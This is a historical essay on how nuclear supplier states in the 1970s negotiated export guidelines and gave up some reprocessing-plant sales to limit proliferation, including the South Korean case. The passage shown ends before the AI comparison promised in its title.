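# Nuclear supplier states forgoing export deals for nonproliferation in the 1970s, and what it implies for AI

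## What was being sold, and why did it become alarming after 1974?

Nuclear supplier states are countries that sell reactors, reactor fuel and the plants that produce or process that fuel. In the mid-1970s there were only a handful, mainly the United States, Canada, France, West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union, and for a few years some of them gave up export deals. Under pressure mostly from the United States, France lost the sale of one plant to South Korea and cancelled the sale of another to Pakistan. West Germany kept a very large contract with Brazil but renounced later sales of reprocessing plants, and the United States restricted its own industry. The disputed plants had peaceful uses and willing buyers, but they could also produce material for nuclear weapons. Governments have faced a comparable choice since 2022 over the machines that make advanced computer chips, and they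 may face it over artificial intelligence (AI) itself.

### Two plants and a reactor

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form whose nuclei split easily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Light-water reactors, the most common kind of power reactor by the 1970s, need fuel with 2 to 3 per cent uranium-235, according to a 1975 report by the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. American plants at the time did this by turning the uranium into a gas and sending it through a long chain of separating stages, each of which enriched it very slightly.

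Weapons take uranium enriched to more than 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment is already done by the time uranium reaches the 3 per cent used in reactor fuel. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. An ideal plant has to remove about 770 of the others to reach 3 per cent, and only some 225 more to reach 90 per cent. A country that can enrich its own reactor fuel is therefore well on the way to being able to enrich uranium for a bomb.

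Plutonium offers a second route to a bomb. While a reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium, which stays in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, which is possible because plutonium and uranium are different elements. *Findings on Plutonium* (Edwards, 1998) cites the Ford/MITRE report, a 1977 American policy study, as saying that either plutonium or highly enriched uranium can be used to make a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, estimates that about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, could be enough for one bomb.

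A power reactor alone gives its owner far less ability to make a bomb than an enrichment or reprocessing plant does. The fresh fuel is too weak to explode, and the plutonium in the used fuel can't be recovered without a plant to extract it. The owner also has to keep buying fuel. The State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, written for President Ford, treated this dependence as a policy tool, because a country that needed American fuel every year or so had a reason to keep the promises it had made to get it. A country with the full fuel cycle, from the uranium mine to the reprocessing plant, would have no such reason. Enrichment and reprocessing plants, along with the equipment and know-how for them, therefore came to be called sensitive technology, while reactors did not. The distinction is one of degree, since a state with a reactor could try to build a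 small reprocessing plant of its own, and India had one.

In 1974 it was normal for a foreign government to want a reprocessing plant, and the United States still planned to use such plants itself. Separated plutonium can go back into reactors as fuel, and the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both ran the American enrichment plants and regulated the industry, was counting on this. It estimated that recycled plutonium could fuel another 44,000 megawatts of power stations, and its regulatory staff had reached a preliminary view in favour of recycling. Three American reprocessing plants were due to open by 1977 or 1978, although the GAO noted that none was then operating and that the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to wait until the plutonium was better protected.

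### What the treaty left open

The main legal restraint on this trade was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and accept IAEA accounting and inspection, called safeguards, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Article III bars all members from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Text of the Treaty*). The article also requires that safeguards "avoid hampering" members' economic or technological development.

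In return, Article IV calls the peaceful use of nuclear energy an "inalienable right" and entitles members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Some governments joined for this reason. West Germany disliked giving up more of its sovereignty, but *Roots of Animosity* (Hilfrich 2014), a history drawn largely from German archives, finds that it signed mainly because the treaty guaranteed civilian use and export rights.

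Together, the two articles set a condition on exports but did not rule out any kind of plant, so a reprocessing plant under inspection was as lawful an export as a reactor under inspection. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) identifies this as the gap that American officials later set out to fill. It also identifies a second gap in Article III, which covers material and equipment but does not mention technology as such. Article III therefore did not cover blueprints and training, and the Zangger Committee, a group of exporters drawing up a list of goods that required safeguards, also left them out.

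Inspectors can detect that a government has taken nuclear material, but they cannot stop it from doing so. The IAEA says safeguards deter diversion through "the risk of early detection". Early detection helps a good deal when a government would still need many months to turn low-enriched fuel into a weapon, but it helps less when the government already holds separated plutonium. A treaty member could also legally build up a stock of separated plutonium under inspection, then withdraw on three months' notice under Article X.

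Several of the countries that mattered had not joined the treaty. France, already an important exporter, had refused to sign, so Article III did not bind it. Pakistan and India had also stayed out. Brazil had declined on the ground that the treaty limited its sovereignty, as the American ambassador reported in the State Department's *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State*. A buyer outside the treaty had to accept safeguards only on goods that a supplier sold with that condition, and could run other nuclear facilities without inspections. The treaty did not oblige exporters to demand full-scope safeguards, which would have closed this loophole by requiring the buyer to open every nuclear facility in the country to inspectors.

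Washington also had a commercial reason to worry about France selling from outside the treaty. In March 1974 an American interagency committee warned that other exporters might drop their own conditions if they expected France to win sales by asking for weaker guarantees. According to the National Security Archive, the committee was already proposing talks among the sellers of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

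### India's test

Two months later, on 18 May 1974, India set off what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. CIRUS could run on natural uranium because it used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen than ordinary water. The United States had provided the heavy water. India therefore didn't need an enrichment plant, and it had a reprocessing plant at the same site as the reactor, Trombay, that was not under IAEA safeguards.

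Neither supplier had secured much in return. Stewart (2025) writes in *Finally a functional regime* that CIRUS had no safeguards, in part because Canada agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed. The suppliers had only a promise. Schneider (1974) recalled in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department telegram sent on the day of the test, that India had agreed in 1956 to use the heavy water for research into atomic energy "for peaceful purposes". In 1970 the United States told India that it would not count any nuclear explosive as peaceful, whatever its purpose, but India read the agreement differently. Schneider reviewed India's statements and found no deceit, since Indian officials had said only that they were studying such explosions. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had also warned India directly against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device (National Security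 Archive, *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, 2011). A month after the test, the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, conceded to the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

Before India's 1974 test, Hilfrich argues, most governments had treated nuclear weapons and civilian nuclear energy as separate subjects. The test made that separation hard to maintain, at least in Washington. India, which was outside the NPT, had taken equipment that two careful Western governments supplied for research, added a reprocessing plant, and produced an explosion that it could defend as within the terms of the sale. One possible lesson was that suppliers should insist on inspection rather than rely on promises about how equipment would be used. Another was that the reprocessing plant had been the decisive step, so suppliers should not sell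 one to any new buyer. American policy drew on both lessons, but the Indian case supports the second less well than it may seem to, because refusing to sell a plant does little to stop a country that can build its own.

Canada responded by ending its supply of reactor fuel and equipment to India. The Soviet Union, which had privately tried to talk India out of testing, then replaced Canada as a supplier. For the rest of the decade, suppliers that considered withholding exports faced the same problem that another country might provide them instead.

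### Oil prices and a closed order book

The test made Washington more cautious about nuclear exports, but the oil crisis encouraged them. World oil prices had quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and the shortages hit Western Europe harder than the United States. Nuclear power looked like the solution, and France planned to have 50,000 megawatts of it by 1985. Even in 1977, at the height of the quarrel over exports, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told the other Western leaders, "The point of departure is energy needs, not the Non-Proliferation Treaty."

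European companies had also invested heavily in the nuclear industry, which American companies had long dominated, and by Hilfrich's account they had only recently become competitive. West Germany's nuclear industry could not rely on domestic orders alone, as a movement against nuclear power was growing at home. Peter Hermes, the official who negotiated the Brazilian deal, put domestic demand at 40 per cent of the industry's business. Export contracts were therefore close to essential for the companies' survival, and an American request to forgo them sounded much like an attempt to protect American companies' lead in the market.

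The United States was still the only country that sold uranium enrichment abroad on a large scale, using three government plants first built for defence. In fiscal year 1974 the AEC earned $542 million from enrichment, including $381 million from foreign customers. Foreign sales were unusually high that year because Japan had bought $270 million worth in advance. The Soviet Union had begun to offer West Europeans and Japan slightly lower prices and easier terms, and two European consortia, Eurodif and Urenco, had plants planned but not yet built. American law barred fuel exports without a cooperation agreement. As long as customers had no other supplier, the United States could use that agreement to impose controls even on reactors that other countries had built.

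It then ran out of fuel to sell. In 1973 the AEC had begun to require customers to sign eight years before their first delivery, and had set 30 June 1974 as the deadline for reactors that would need fuel between mid-1978 and mid-1982. Europeans showed little interest at first; at the end of May the AEC's Brussels office expected requests for just seven reactors. By the deadline it had 33. The GAO sets out the resulting arithmetic:

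| | Megawatts of reactors |
|---|---|
| Contracts already signed | 273,000 |
| Requests pending | 91,000 |
| Total demand | 364,000 |
| Most that the three plants could fuel | 320,000 |
| Shortfall | 44,000 |

On 9 June 1974, three weeks after the Indian test, the AEC stopped signing long-term contracts, except for reactors in Egypt, Israel and Iran, because President Nixon had promised those countries fuel. On 6 August it announced how it would divide what it had left to sell. All 15 American requests and 33 of the 78 foreign ones would get standard contracts. The other 45 foreign requests would get conditional contracts, which would take effect only if regulators approved the use of plutonium as reactor fuel. Nixon declared the same day that the United States would supply those customers whatever happened. The AEC then stopped taking orders, and a paper in the files of the NRC, the American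 nuclear regulator, put the length of the halt at five years.

None of this was a nonproliferation measure. The government wanted private industry to build the next enrichment plant, partly to avoid spending $7–9 billion of public money through 1985, but private industry was hesitating. By early 1975 two of the three companies behind the leading project, a plant estimated to cost about $3 billion, had withdrawn. The closure still weakened the American position on exports. The interagency study for Ford warned that what it called the "contracting gap" was driving foreign customers to look for other suppliers or start their own enrichment programmes. According to the GAO, as buyers found other sources, the United States might lose the leverage over the spread of weapons that its dominance had given it.

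These pressures combined in Brazil, one of the countries on the conditional list. In the summer of 1975 the American embassy there listed the reasons Brazil had turned towards a fuel cycle of its own: doubts about American fuel, the oil embargo, Washington's repeated refusal to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology, and the Indian test, whose mild reception had persuaded Brazilians that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons were failing. The embassy was wary of the complaint about fuel, however. Brazilian officials who already wanted a deal with West Germany had good reason to exaggerate it, and they had taken the first steps towards that deal well before Washington offered them a conditional contract.

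## How did competing suppliers agree on common export rules?

Exporters had tried twice to agree on common rules before India's test. In the 1960s, when India began looking for a power reactor, the United States brought Western exporters together in the Western Suppliers Group. Stewart finds that its members came to share a view of the problem but never coordinated their controls, because France insisted on deciding exports case by case. The Zangger Committee, which NPT members formed in 1971, got further. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created* lists the committee's three conditions of supply: a promise not to make explosives, IAEA safeguards, and the same terms for any re-export. These conditions applied to goods on a trigger list, so called because exporting anything on it triggers the safeguards requirement.

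The committee's weakness was its tie to the NPT. It existed to interpret Article III, so its list was short, and France stayed out. Charles Van Doren, an American arms control official, told the British that this link had made the whole approach unacceptable to France. He thought in retrospect that the committee might have done better to leave the treaty out of its conclusions. American officials therefore wanted a new forum with no formal connection to the NPT.

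### Kissinger's decision

Henry Kissinger, who had been dismissive of the NPT, took up the idea somewhat reluctantly. At a staff meeting on 2 August 1974, he said he did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote". He argued that any new nuclear state would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened America, so those countries ought to do some of the work. He still decided to go ahead, starting with Moscow and Paris. Later that month, his advisers gave him a choice between a large public conference and a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters. According to the National Security Archive, he chose the discreet meeting, probably because a small group would be easier to manage.

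That autumn the State Department sent the other exporters a paper with five proposals:

1. Buyers without nuclear weapons would promise to use what they bought for peaceful purposes only.
2. All nuclear exports would come under IAEA safeguards, which would also cover any material the buyer produced with them.
3. Suppliers would show "special restraint" in selling weapons-grade material and enrichment or reprocessing technology.
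4. Buyers would protect nuclear materials and plants physically.
5. Suppliers might set stringent conditions on sensitive exports to regions where they could add to the risk of conflict.

The Soviet Union was easy to recruit. It exported little, but it had co-sponsored the NPT with the United States and followed the treaty's norms in its own sales. American officials worried mainly that Moscow would dislike being the only Communist government taking part, so they planned to describe the group as a nucleus that Soviet allies could join later. By 21 December, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada had agreed to attend. West Germany would attend if all the key suppliers did, which meant France had to attend. France and Japan had not replied.

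### What France asked for

France mattered because American officials thought West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. The danger was still that a supplier would undercut its rivals by asking for weaker conditions to win a sale.

French officials told the Americans that they feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and feared looking like a "renegade" if they attended the suppliers' meetings and then disagreed. Kissinger's advisers believed that France had its own reasons to cooperate. It wanted to remain the only nuclear power on the West European mainland, and it was investing in enrichment plants that would lose business if other countries built their own. It also depended on American highly enriched uranium. President Ford asked Giscard to take part when they met in Martinique in December 1974, and several months of secret talks followed. When French officials said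 the group would only agree on the least common denominator, George Vest, who led the American side, replied that this was "the nature of such activities".

Kissinger settled the matter in a letter to the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, which the State Department (1975) telegraphed to Paris on 19 April. He accepted that the suppliers would act only by common agreement, that their meetings would be confidential and informal, and that no institution would enforce their decisions. He wrote that decisions would not apply retroactively to signed contracts "as a general rule", but added that specific situations might "warrant special consideration". This reservation mattered because a strict rule against retroactivity would have protected the sales that worried Washington most. France's contracts with South Korea and Pakistan and West Germany's with Brazil were all signed or close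 to it.

France also wanted something for its exporters. It hoped to sell the Soviet Union between six and twelve power reactors, but the Western allies controlled their sales to Communist countries through a committee called CoCom, in which each member could veto the others' exports. France asked the United States for easier approval of such sales in CoCom, less American control over French companies that built reactors under American licences, and an end to the rule that the Soviet Union must return the leftover uranium when it enriched fuel for Western customers. Kissinger promised to consider French complaints about licensing and CoCom, and American officials understood that France would see progress on its requests as partly in exchange for attending the talks on limiting nuclear exports.

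The US arms control agency and parts of the State Department thought Kissinger was conceding too much and wanted him to intervene strongly against the sales to South Korea and Brazil. Sonnenfeldt, Lodal and Elliott (1975) advised against this in *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State (Sonnenfeldt)*, because badgering other suppliers about whether to sell reprocessing plants at all could wreck the talks. They believed that small reprocessing plants made no economic sense, but advised him not to dwell on that argument because competitors might suspect the United States of trying to take their business.

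### The fight over full-scope safeguards

The seven governments met in London on 23 April 1975. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal* reports general agreement on a ban on explosives, IAEA safeguards on exported items, physical security and conditions on re-export. The suppliers disagreed about enrichment and reprocessing plants. France would not make their sale conditional on safeguards over the buyer's entire fuel cycle, and West Germany generally supported France. The others, whatever their own views, would not accept stricter conditions than France did. Each government would be strict only if its competitors were too, so the least strict supplier set the terms for everyone.

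Canada, after its experience with CIRUS, pressed hardest for full-scope safeguards, a term its diplomats brought into use. Another argument for these safeguards was fairness, since countries outside the NPT had promised less but were getting easier terms from suppliers, having to accept inspection only of what they imported.

France called the Canadian proposal "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations". This was largely accurate, since a full-scope rule would have required any country buying a reactor to accept the treaty's inspections, even if it had not signed the treaty. France also did not want to join other suppliers against countries outside the treaty. Before the September meeting, British officials estimated that four of the seven governments favoured full-scope safeguards and that two more would agree if France did.

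Britain sought a compromise based on a principle negotiators called "contamination," under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. Inspections would therefore spread through a buyer's nuclear industry along with the imported fuel. The Americans doubted that France would like this much better. In September, French officials argued that a traditional version of the principle, under which safeguards followed any material produced in an exported plant, would have nearly the same effect as the Canadian rule. That was true only for countries whose nuclear industry depended on imports. A government that built its own reactor and fueled it with its own uranium would still have escaped inspection.

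The United States had put the substance of full-scope safeguards in its original paper, but Kissinger would not side with Canada against France. Elliott and Lodal explained why in a second memorandum to him before the September meeting. The United States could probably have isolated France and West Germany with support from most of the other suppliers, but its nuclear exports gave it little leverage over either, it had promised not to isolate France, and the talks might collapse. They warned him that the agreement within reach would still permit the sales to Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan, and that the public expected more. When Kissinger visited Ottawa in October, Pierre Trudeau was still arguing for full-scope safeguards and complained about the role of "crass business interests". Canada then gave way, and in return France agreed only that the group could consider full-scope safeguards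 again later.

In private, France was already prepared to be stricter than its public position suggested. *Page 36 from FCO 66751*, a summary of a British file, records that French officials told the Americans they planned to voluntarily require buyers of French exports to put any future reprocessing plant under safeguards, even one the buyer built without help. The Americans were relieved and decided not to tell other governments, for fear of offending France. France seems to have objected less to strict conditions than to accepting them under pressure from a group.

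### What the suppliers agreed to do

The negotiators settled the text on 5 November 1975. Each government would adopt the shared guidelines as its own policy rather than sign a treaty, and no court or agency could enforce them. The version in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978) includes 1977 amendments to three paragraphs but otherwise follows the 1975 agreement. The guidelines use "should" throughout, even for firm conditions.

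| Paragraph | What the supplier should do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sell only if the buyer's government formally rules out any nuclear explosive | Condition of sale |
| 3 | Agree with the buyer on physical protection of materials and plants | Condition of sale |
| 4 | Sell only under IAEA safeguards, with exceptions only after consulting the other suppliers | Condition of sale |
| 6 | Require safeguards on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants that use or copy the supplier's technology | Condition of sale |
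| 8 | Require the buyer of an enrichment plant not to enrich above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent | Condition of sale |
| 10 | Require the same promises on re-export, and the supplier's own consent for the most sensitive items | Condition of sale |
| 7 | "Exercise restraint" in selling sensitive plants, technology and weapons-usable material, and encourage multinational plants | Left to the supplier |
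| 9 | Seek a say in how the buyer reprocesses, stores and uses weapons-usable material | Where "appropriate and practicable" |
| 11–13 | Cooperate on security, support IAEA inspectors and encourage plant designs that are easy to inspect | General support |
| 14 | Consult on sensitive sales, and on a common response if a buyer breaks its promises | Consultation |

Paragraph 15 adds a general duty of prudence. Paragraph 5 lets the group reconsider its safeguards requirements, but paragraph 16 requires every member to consent to any change.

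Paragraph 6, the most inventive, made up for the omission of technology from Article III by requiring safeguards on plants that the buyer later built with the supplier's technology. Proving that a buyer had copied a design would have been very hard, so the suppliers agreed to presume it. If a country imported a reprocessing plant that used solvent extraction, for example, then for at least the next 20 years any other solvent extraction plant it opened would count as a copy and need safeguards. But the definition of technology covered only technical data "in physical form", such as drawings, and not what trained engineers remembered.

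These rules would have closed much of the gap that India had used. CIRUS, its heavy water and its plutonium would all have needed safeguards. But the rules still allowed suppliers to sell reprocessing plants. The United States had wanted suppliers to take part in running every enrichment or reprocessing plant they exported, but after strong opposition, suppliers agreed only to "encourage" this. The guidelines did not define "restraint" or name any country to which it applied.

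*Memorandum From David Elliott and John Marcum* told the White House that the agreement would not prevent another transfer like the one from West Germany to Brazil. France soon relied on this limitation. In March 1976, Sauvagnargues answered Kissinger's objections to the sale to Pakistan by arguing that it was in keeping with the London principles, according to the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). But Elliott and Marcum thought the discussions had made France and West Germany more alert to proliferation. They passed on a report that France had decided against further exports of reprocessing technology, apparently including the sale to South Korea. If they were right, the talks influenced French policy more than the text of the agreement did.

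### More members and less agreement

During 1976 the group, by then known as the London Club and later as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), admitted Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Switzerland had joined by 1977, bringing the membership to fifteen. The members considered admitting Australia, an important source of uranium, but feared that they would then have to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon as well. They also discussed associating "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision.

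At the June 1976 meeting, the United States proposed a "long term and stable regime of restraint" on sensitive exports, which would have amounted to a collective moratorium on new sales. Most members, including France, were receptive, but West Germany was uncomfortable because of its contract with Brazil. Even Britain had doubts about a complete halt. When Ford announced a new export policy that autumn, British officials noted that, at their urging, he had called for restraint rather than an outright moratorium. The group never adopted a moratorium, but France declared its own halt to new reprocessing sales in December 1976, and West Germany did the same in 1977.

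President Jimmy Carter, who took office in January 1977, reversed Kissinger's position and asked the group to adopt full-scope safeguards. France and West Germany still refused. By September the group was close to breaking up, according to a State Department telegram (1977). France was threatening to stop participating actively because the others kept pressing it, and the Soviet Union was threatening to leave because France and West Germany were blocking stronger rules. By then the American delegation mainly wanted to keep the group together. It succeeded, and also secured a slightly stronger text and a French promise to meet again in 1978 "as necessary".

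The members also decided to publish the guidelines. The United States would have preferred to wait until the guidelines included full-scope safeguards, but outsiders were attacking the group as a secret cartel and probably thought its rules were stricter than they were. The fifteen governments sent the text to the IAEA on 11 January 1978, and the agency published it in February. The agreement was uneven, as several covering letters made clear. Poland and Czechoslovakia announced that they would sell only to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland admitted that they could not yet fully apply the rules on technology because they lacked the necessary laws.

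The meetings stopped after a working group met in the early summer of 1978. Carter had launched an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, and members were reluctant to meet before it finished. Joseph Nye, his senior official for nonproliferation, later told Stewart that the study had shelved full-scope safeguards. France argued that further meetings would revive suspicion in developing countries. Also in 1978, Britain found that Pakistan was buying inverters, electrical devices with many industrial uses that can also drive uranium centrifuges. The trigger list did not cover such dual-use goods, and because the group was not meeting, Britain had to ask other exporting governments one at a time to stop selling them.

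### From Iraq to India

The group met again in The Hague in March 1991, after the Gulf War had exposed a secret Iraqi nuclear programme for which Iraq had bought dual-use goods abroad. The dispute of 1975 then ended quickly, because France told other governments that month that it was now ready to accept full-scope safeguards. It joined the NPT in August 1992. At a meeting in Warsaw in spring 1992, the members made full-scope safeguards a condition of all significant new exports to countries without nuclear weapons. They kept a softer form of the old rule on retroactivity, under which suppliers could honour existing contracts but were expected to bring them into line as soon as possible.

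The members also agreed to control dual-use goods, meet at least once a year, and send each other denial notices when they refused an export licence. The notices made it harder for a buyer to turn to a less well-informed seller. The group had no such mechanism in the 1970s, and Stewart argues that it became a working regime only with these changes.

In September 2008, at American urging, the members exempted India from the full-scope requirement, although India had not joined the NPT and kept its military plants closed to inspectors. The group had been formed because of India's nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive says the exception "haunts the nonproliferation regime". India applied to join the group in 2016, but China objected to admitting a country outside the treaty, and one objection is enough to block an application because the group decides by consensus.

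The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew to 48 governments, and in 2026 it remains a voluntary body that acts by consensus. It did not add criteria to its restraint clause until 2011. One of them is that a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology should belong to the NPT. The amended text, reproduced by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012), still begins by saying that suppliers should exercise "a policy of restraint".

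### A cartel, or protection against being undercut?

The guidelines did not limit output or divide up customers to keep prices high, as an ordinary cartel does. The critics' broader complaint was that countries that already had the technology were setting terms for those that did not, and this complaint had considerable merit. The rules covered only exports to countries without nuclear weapons. In 1977 West Germany, with some support from Japan and Canada, tried to change this and failed. Britain's own aims in the negotiations included protecting its status as a nuclear weapon state and sparing its nuclear industry unnecessary burdens. The buyers had no part in drafting the rules, although Article IV of the NPT had promised the treaty's members the fullest possible exchange of technology.

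Yet France and West Germany, which had contracts to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants, made sure the guidelines allowed such sales. A cartel of this kind would have wanted above all to stop those sales, since the plants freed customers from relying on foreign fuel suppliers.

The other reading is that the group let each seller demand safeguards without losing the order to a rival. Most of the governments that wrote to the IAEA in 1978 gave this as a purpose, citing the need to remove safeguards "from the field of commercial competition". France had told the British in 1975 that it would go no further than harmonising rules to prevent such distortions of competition. The suppliers also did not fully trust one another. *Page 30 from FCO 66759*, a summary of another British file, records a December 1975 consensus that no supplier should use its right of consent over a buyer's plans to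 gain a commercial advantage.

This second reading fits the evidence better, but only for the conditions attached to a sale. After 1975 a French company could insist on IAEA inspections with some confidence that its West German competitor would do the same. A government that refused to sell a reprocessing plant had no such assurance, because the guidelines allowed a rival to offer one under safeguards. The contracts with South Korea, Pakistan and Brazil therefore stayed outside the common rules, and the United States raised them with each government separately.

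## Why did South Korea give up its French reprocessing plant?

The United States put most of its pressure on South Korea, the buyer, rather than on France. South Korea cancelled the reprocessing plant in January 1976, about five months after the first American request, and France accepted the cancellation. By then the order for this small plant was endangering two much larger purchases, a power reactor from the United States and another from Canada.

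### Park's plans and the French contract

President Park Chung-hee had some reason to doubt American protection. North Korean commandos had tried to kill him in 1968, and Washington had opposed any retaliation. By the end of 1971 President Nixon had withdrawn 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea, over Park's objections. *The Failed Plan* (Han 2023) traces Park's policy of self-reliance in defence, and his interest in nuclear weapons, to these years.

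Washington learned of South Korea's plans for nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1974. That November, Henry Kissinger's aides reported that President Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977 (Burr 2017, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*). The aides thought South Korea could have a bomb by 1980 if it violated its safeguards. An interagency study two months later estimated that it could take up to ten years. In June 1975, Park told *The Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop a nuclear capability if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. Yoon (2008), in *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons*, reported that newly opened South Korean foreign ministry files showed Park pursuing a bomb until early 1976.

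Officials in Washington disagreed about how far Park had gone toward a nuclear weapon. *Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975), a November 1975 memorandum setting out Kissinger's options, records a dissent from the State Department's science bureau. The bureau thought Park might not have decided to build a weapon and might only want the ability to build one at short notice. It also questioned how hard the United States could legitimately press a member of the NPT to give up a plant with a plausible peaceful use. The other bureaus replied that Park needed the plant whether he wanted a weapon or only the ability to build one.

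South Korea had first looked for a reprocessing plant in the United States and Japan. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, found that American opposition blocked those efforts in early 1972, and that the government turned to France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, in May. They exchanged a memorandum of understanding in October 1974. On 12 April 1975 South Korea signed a contract with Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles, which was to build the plant. South Korea had ratified the NPT a few weeks earlier, and in September the IAEA's board approved safeguards for the project. The sale was therefore lawful, and it met the main conditions the suppliers were then negotiating in London.

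Korean officials described the plant as a laboratory for training and research. The Americans calculated that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, which is enough for two bombs by the IAEA's measure. Burr estimates that it is enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. In October 1975 the South Korean ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon, argued that the plant was too small to make weapons material. Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, responded with the 20-kilogram figure. Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating" and that his government might have to cancel the project if Washington insisted.

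### Two refusals

Before asking South Korea to cancel the plant, the United States secured a veto over reprocessing. In June 1975 it sent Seoul a note interpreting their nuclear cooperation agreement to mean that South Korea could not reprocess used fuel from American-supplied reactors without American consent. South Korea accepted this within weeks. Lodal and Elliott, of Kissinger's own staff, called the legal argument "our tortured interpretation" in a memorandum that summer, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*.

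Lodal and Elliott also gave Kissinger reasons to hesitate before demanding an end to the plant. Stopping it would not remove South Korea's motives for wanting a bomb, and the country could later go to another supplier or build a plant itself. The demand would also be considerably stricter than any rules the suppliers were likely to agree on in London. If South Korea later ordered a plant from West Germany under those rules, the United States would find it harder to object. State Department officials pressed Kissinger to act anyway, and he agreed in August.

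Richard Sneider, the American ambassador, then asked the science minister, Choe Hyung-sup, to cancel the plant. Choe was surprised and called the plant a "learning tool". Senior staff at the Korean atomic research institute asked whether the United States could really forbid their country a legitimate part of the nuclear business. On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, formally refused, saying that South Korea could not cancel without losing its credibility with France. Sneider answered that South Korea was now putting an American reactor loan at risk. On 23 October Lho refused again, but this time said only that cancellation was impossible "at this stage".

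South Korea offered a compromise that would let American inspectors visit the plant as well as those from the IAEA. The science bureau was willing to consider this if South Korea also accepted limits on how much plutonium it kept. Most of Kissinger's advisers were unwilling, because they thought inspections would make the United States vouch for a programme it distrusted, and South Korea could later expel the inspectors. They also remembered Israel's Dimona reactor, where Israeli restrictions had made American visits so ineffective that Washington gave them up. Myron Kratzer, who headed the science bureau at the time, had told a visiting Korean official that the basic American concern was the physical presence of a plutonium plant in South Korea, not whether safeguards worked.

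Sneider proposed a softer course, asking Park to delay the plant for two or three years while hinting that Washington understood his interest in a nuclear option. Habib and Lord rejected the hint because it would seem to condone a weapons programme, but they kept an unconditional five-year delay as a fallback. They thought that South Korea was partly bluffing and that it expected the Americans to back down. On 2 December Kissinger approved a tougher approach to the prime minister, and to Park if that failed.

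### What South Korea stood to lose

The United States pressured South Korea mainly by threatening to withhold loans for a nuclear reactor. The Export-Import Bank, a US government agency that finances foreign purchases of American goods, planned to provide $249 million in credits for Kori-2, South Korea's second American-built power reactor. Sneider was to warn that if South Korea went ahead with the reprocessing plant, the administration would withdraw its request for Congress to approve the credits. The threat was credible because the responsible congressional committees had already told the administration that they were unlikely to approve the credits unless South Korea cancelled the plant. Carrying out the threat would also have hurt the American company that hoped to build the reactor.

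But South Korea could have bought reactors elsewhere. French companies were discussing the sale of two, and Habib and Lord feared that these might replace later American orders and perhaps even Kori-2. French reactors would also have weakened the American veto over reprocessing. The veto applied only to fuel from reactors the United States had supplied, so South Korea could have reprocessed used fuel from a French reactor at the French plant. American pressure therefore depended on France not using the dispute to win reactor orders, and on Canada not offering easier terms.

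Canada had been negotiating since 1973 to sell South Korea a CANDU, a power reactor that runs on natural uranium. A CANDU can take new fuel while it is running, which makes the plutonium in its used fuel harder to account for. At first Canada had also wanted to sell a research reactor of the kind that supplied India's plutonium. According to *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime* (Jang 2017), Canada responded to India's nuclear test by separating the research reactor from the deal, offering only vaguely to discuss it later, and demanding a veto over reprocessing the CANDU's fuel. In January 1975 it told Seoul that it would reconsider the sale unless South Korea ratified the NPT.

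South Korea ratified in March. Jang finds that the South Korean cabinet had settled the matter before Washington pressed seriously, although historians have often credited American pressure. Canada had a lot to offer, including reactor loans that Korean officials put at about 570 million Canadian dollars. But some Canadian ministers had worried in December 1974 that pushing too hard would hand the sale to the United States.

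Even after ratification, Canada was uneasy about the French plant and delayed signing its nuclear agreement with South Korea, which was due by 26 January 1976. In December 1975, Washington asked the Canadians to make their own request that the plant be cancelled and to consider what pressure they could apply through the reactor sale, and Canada soon hardened its demands.

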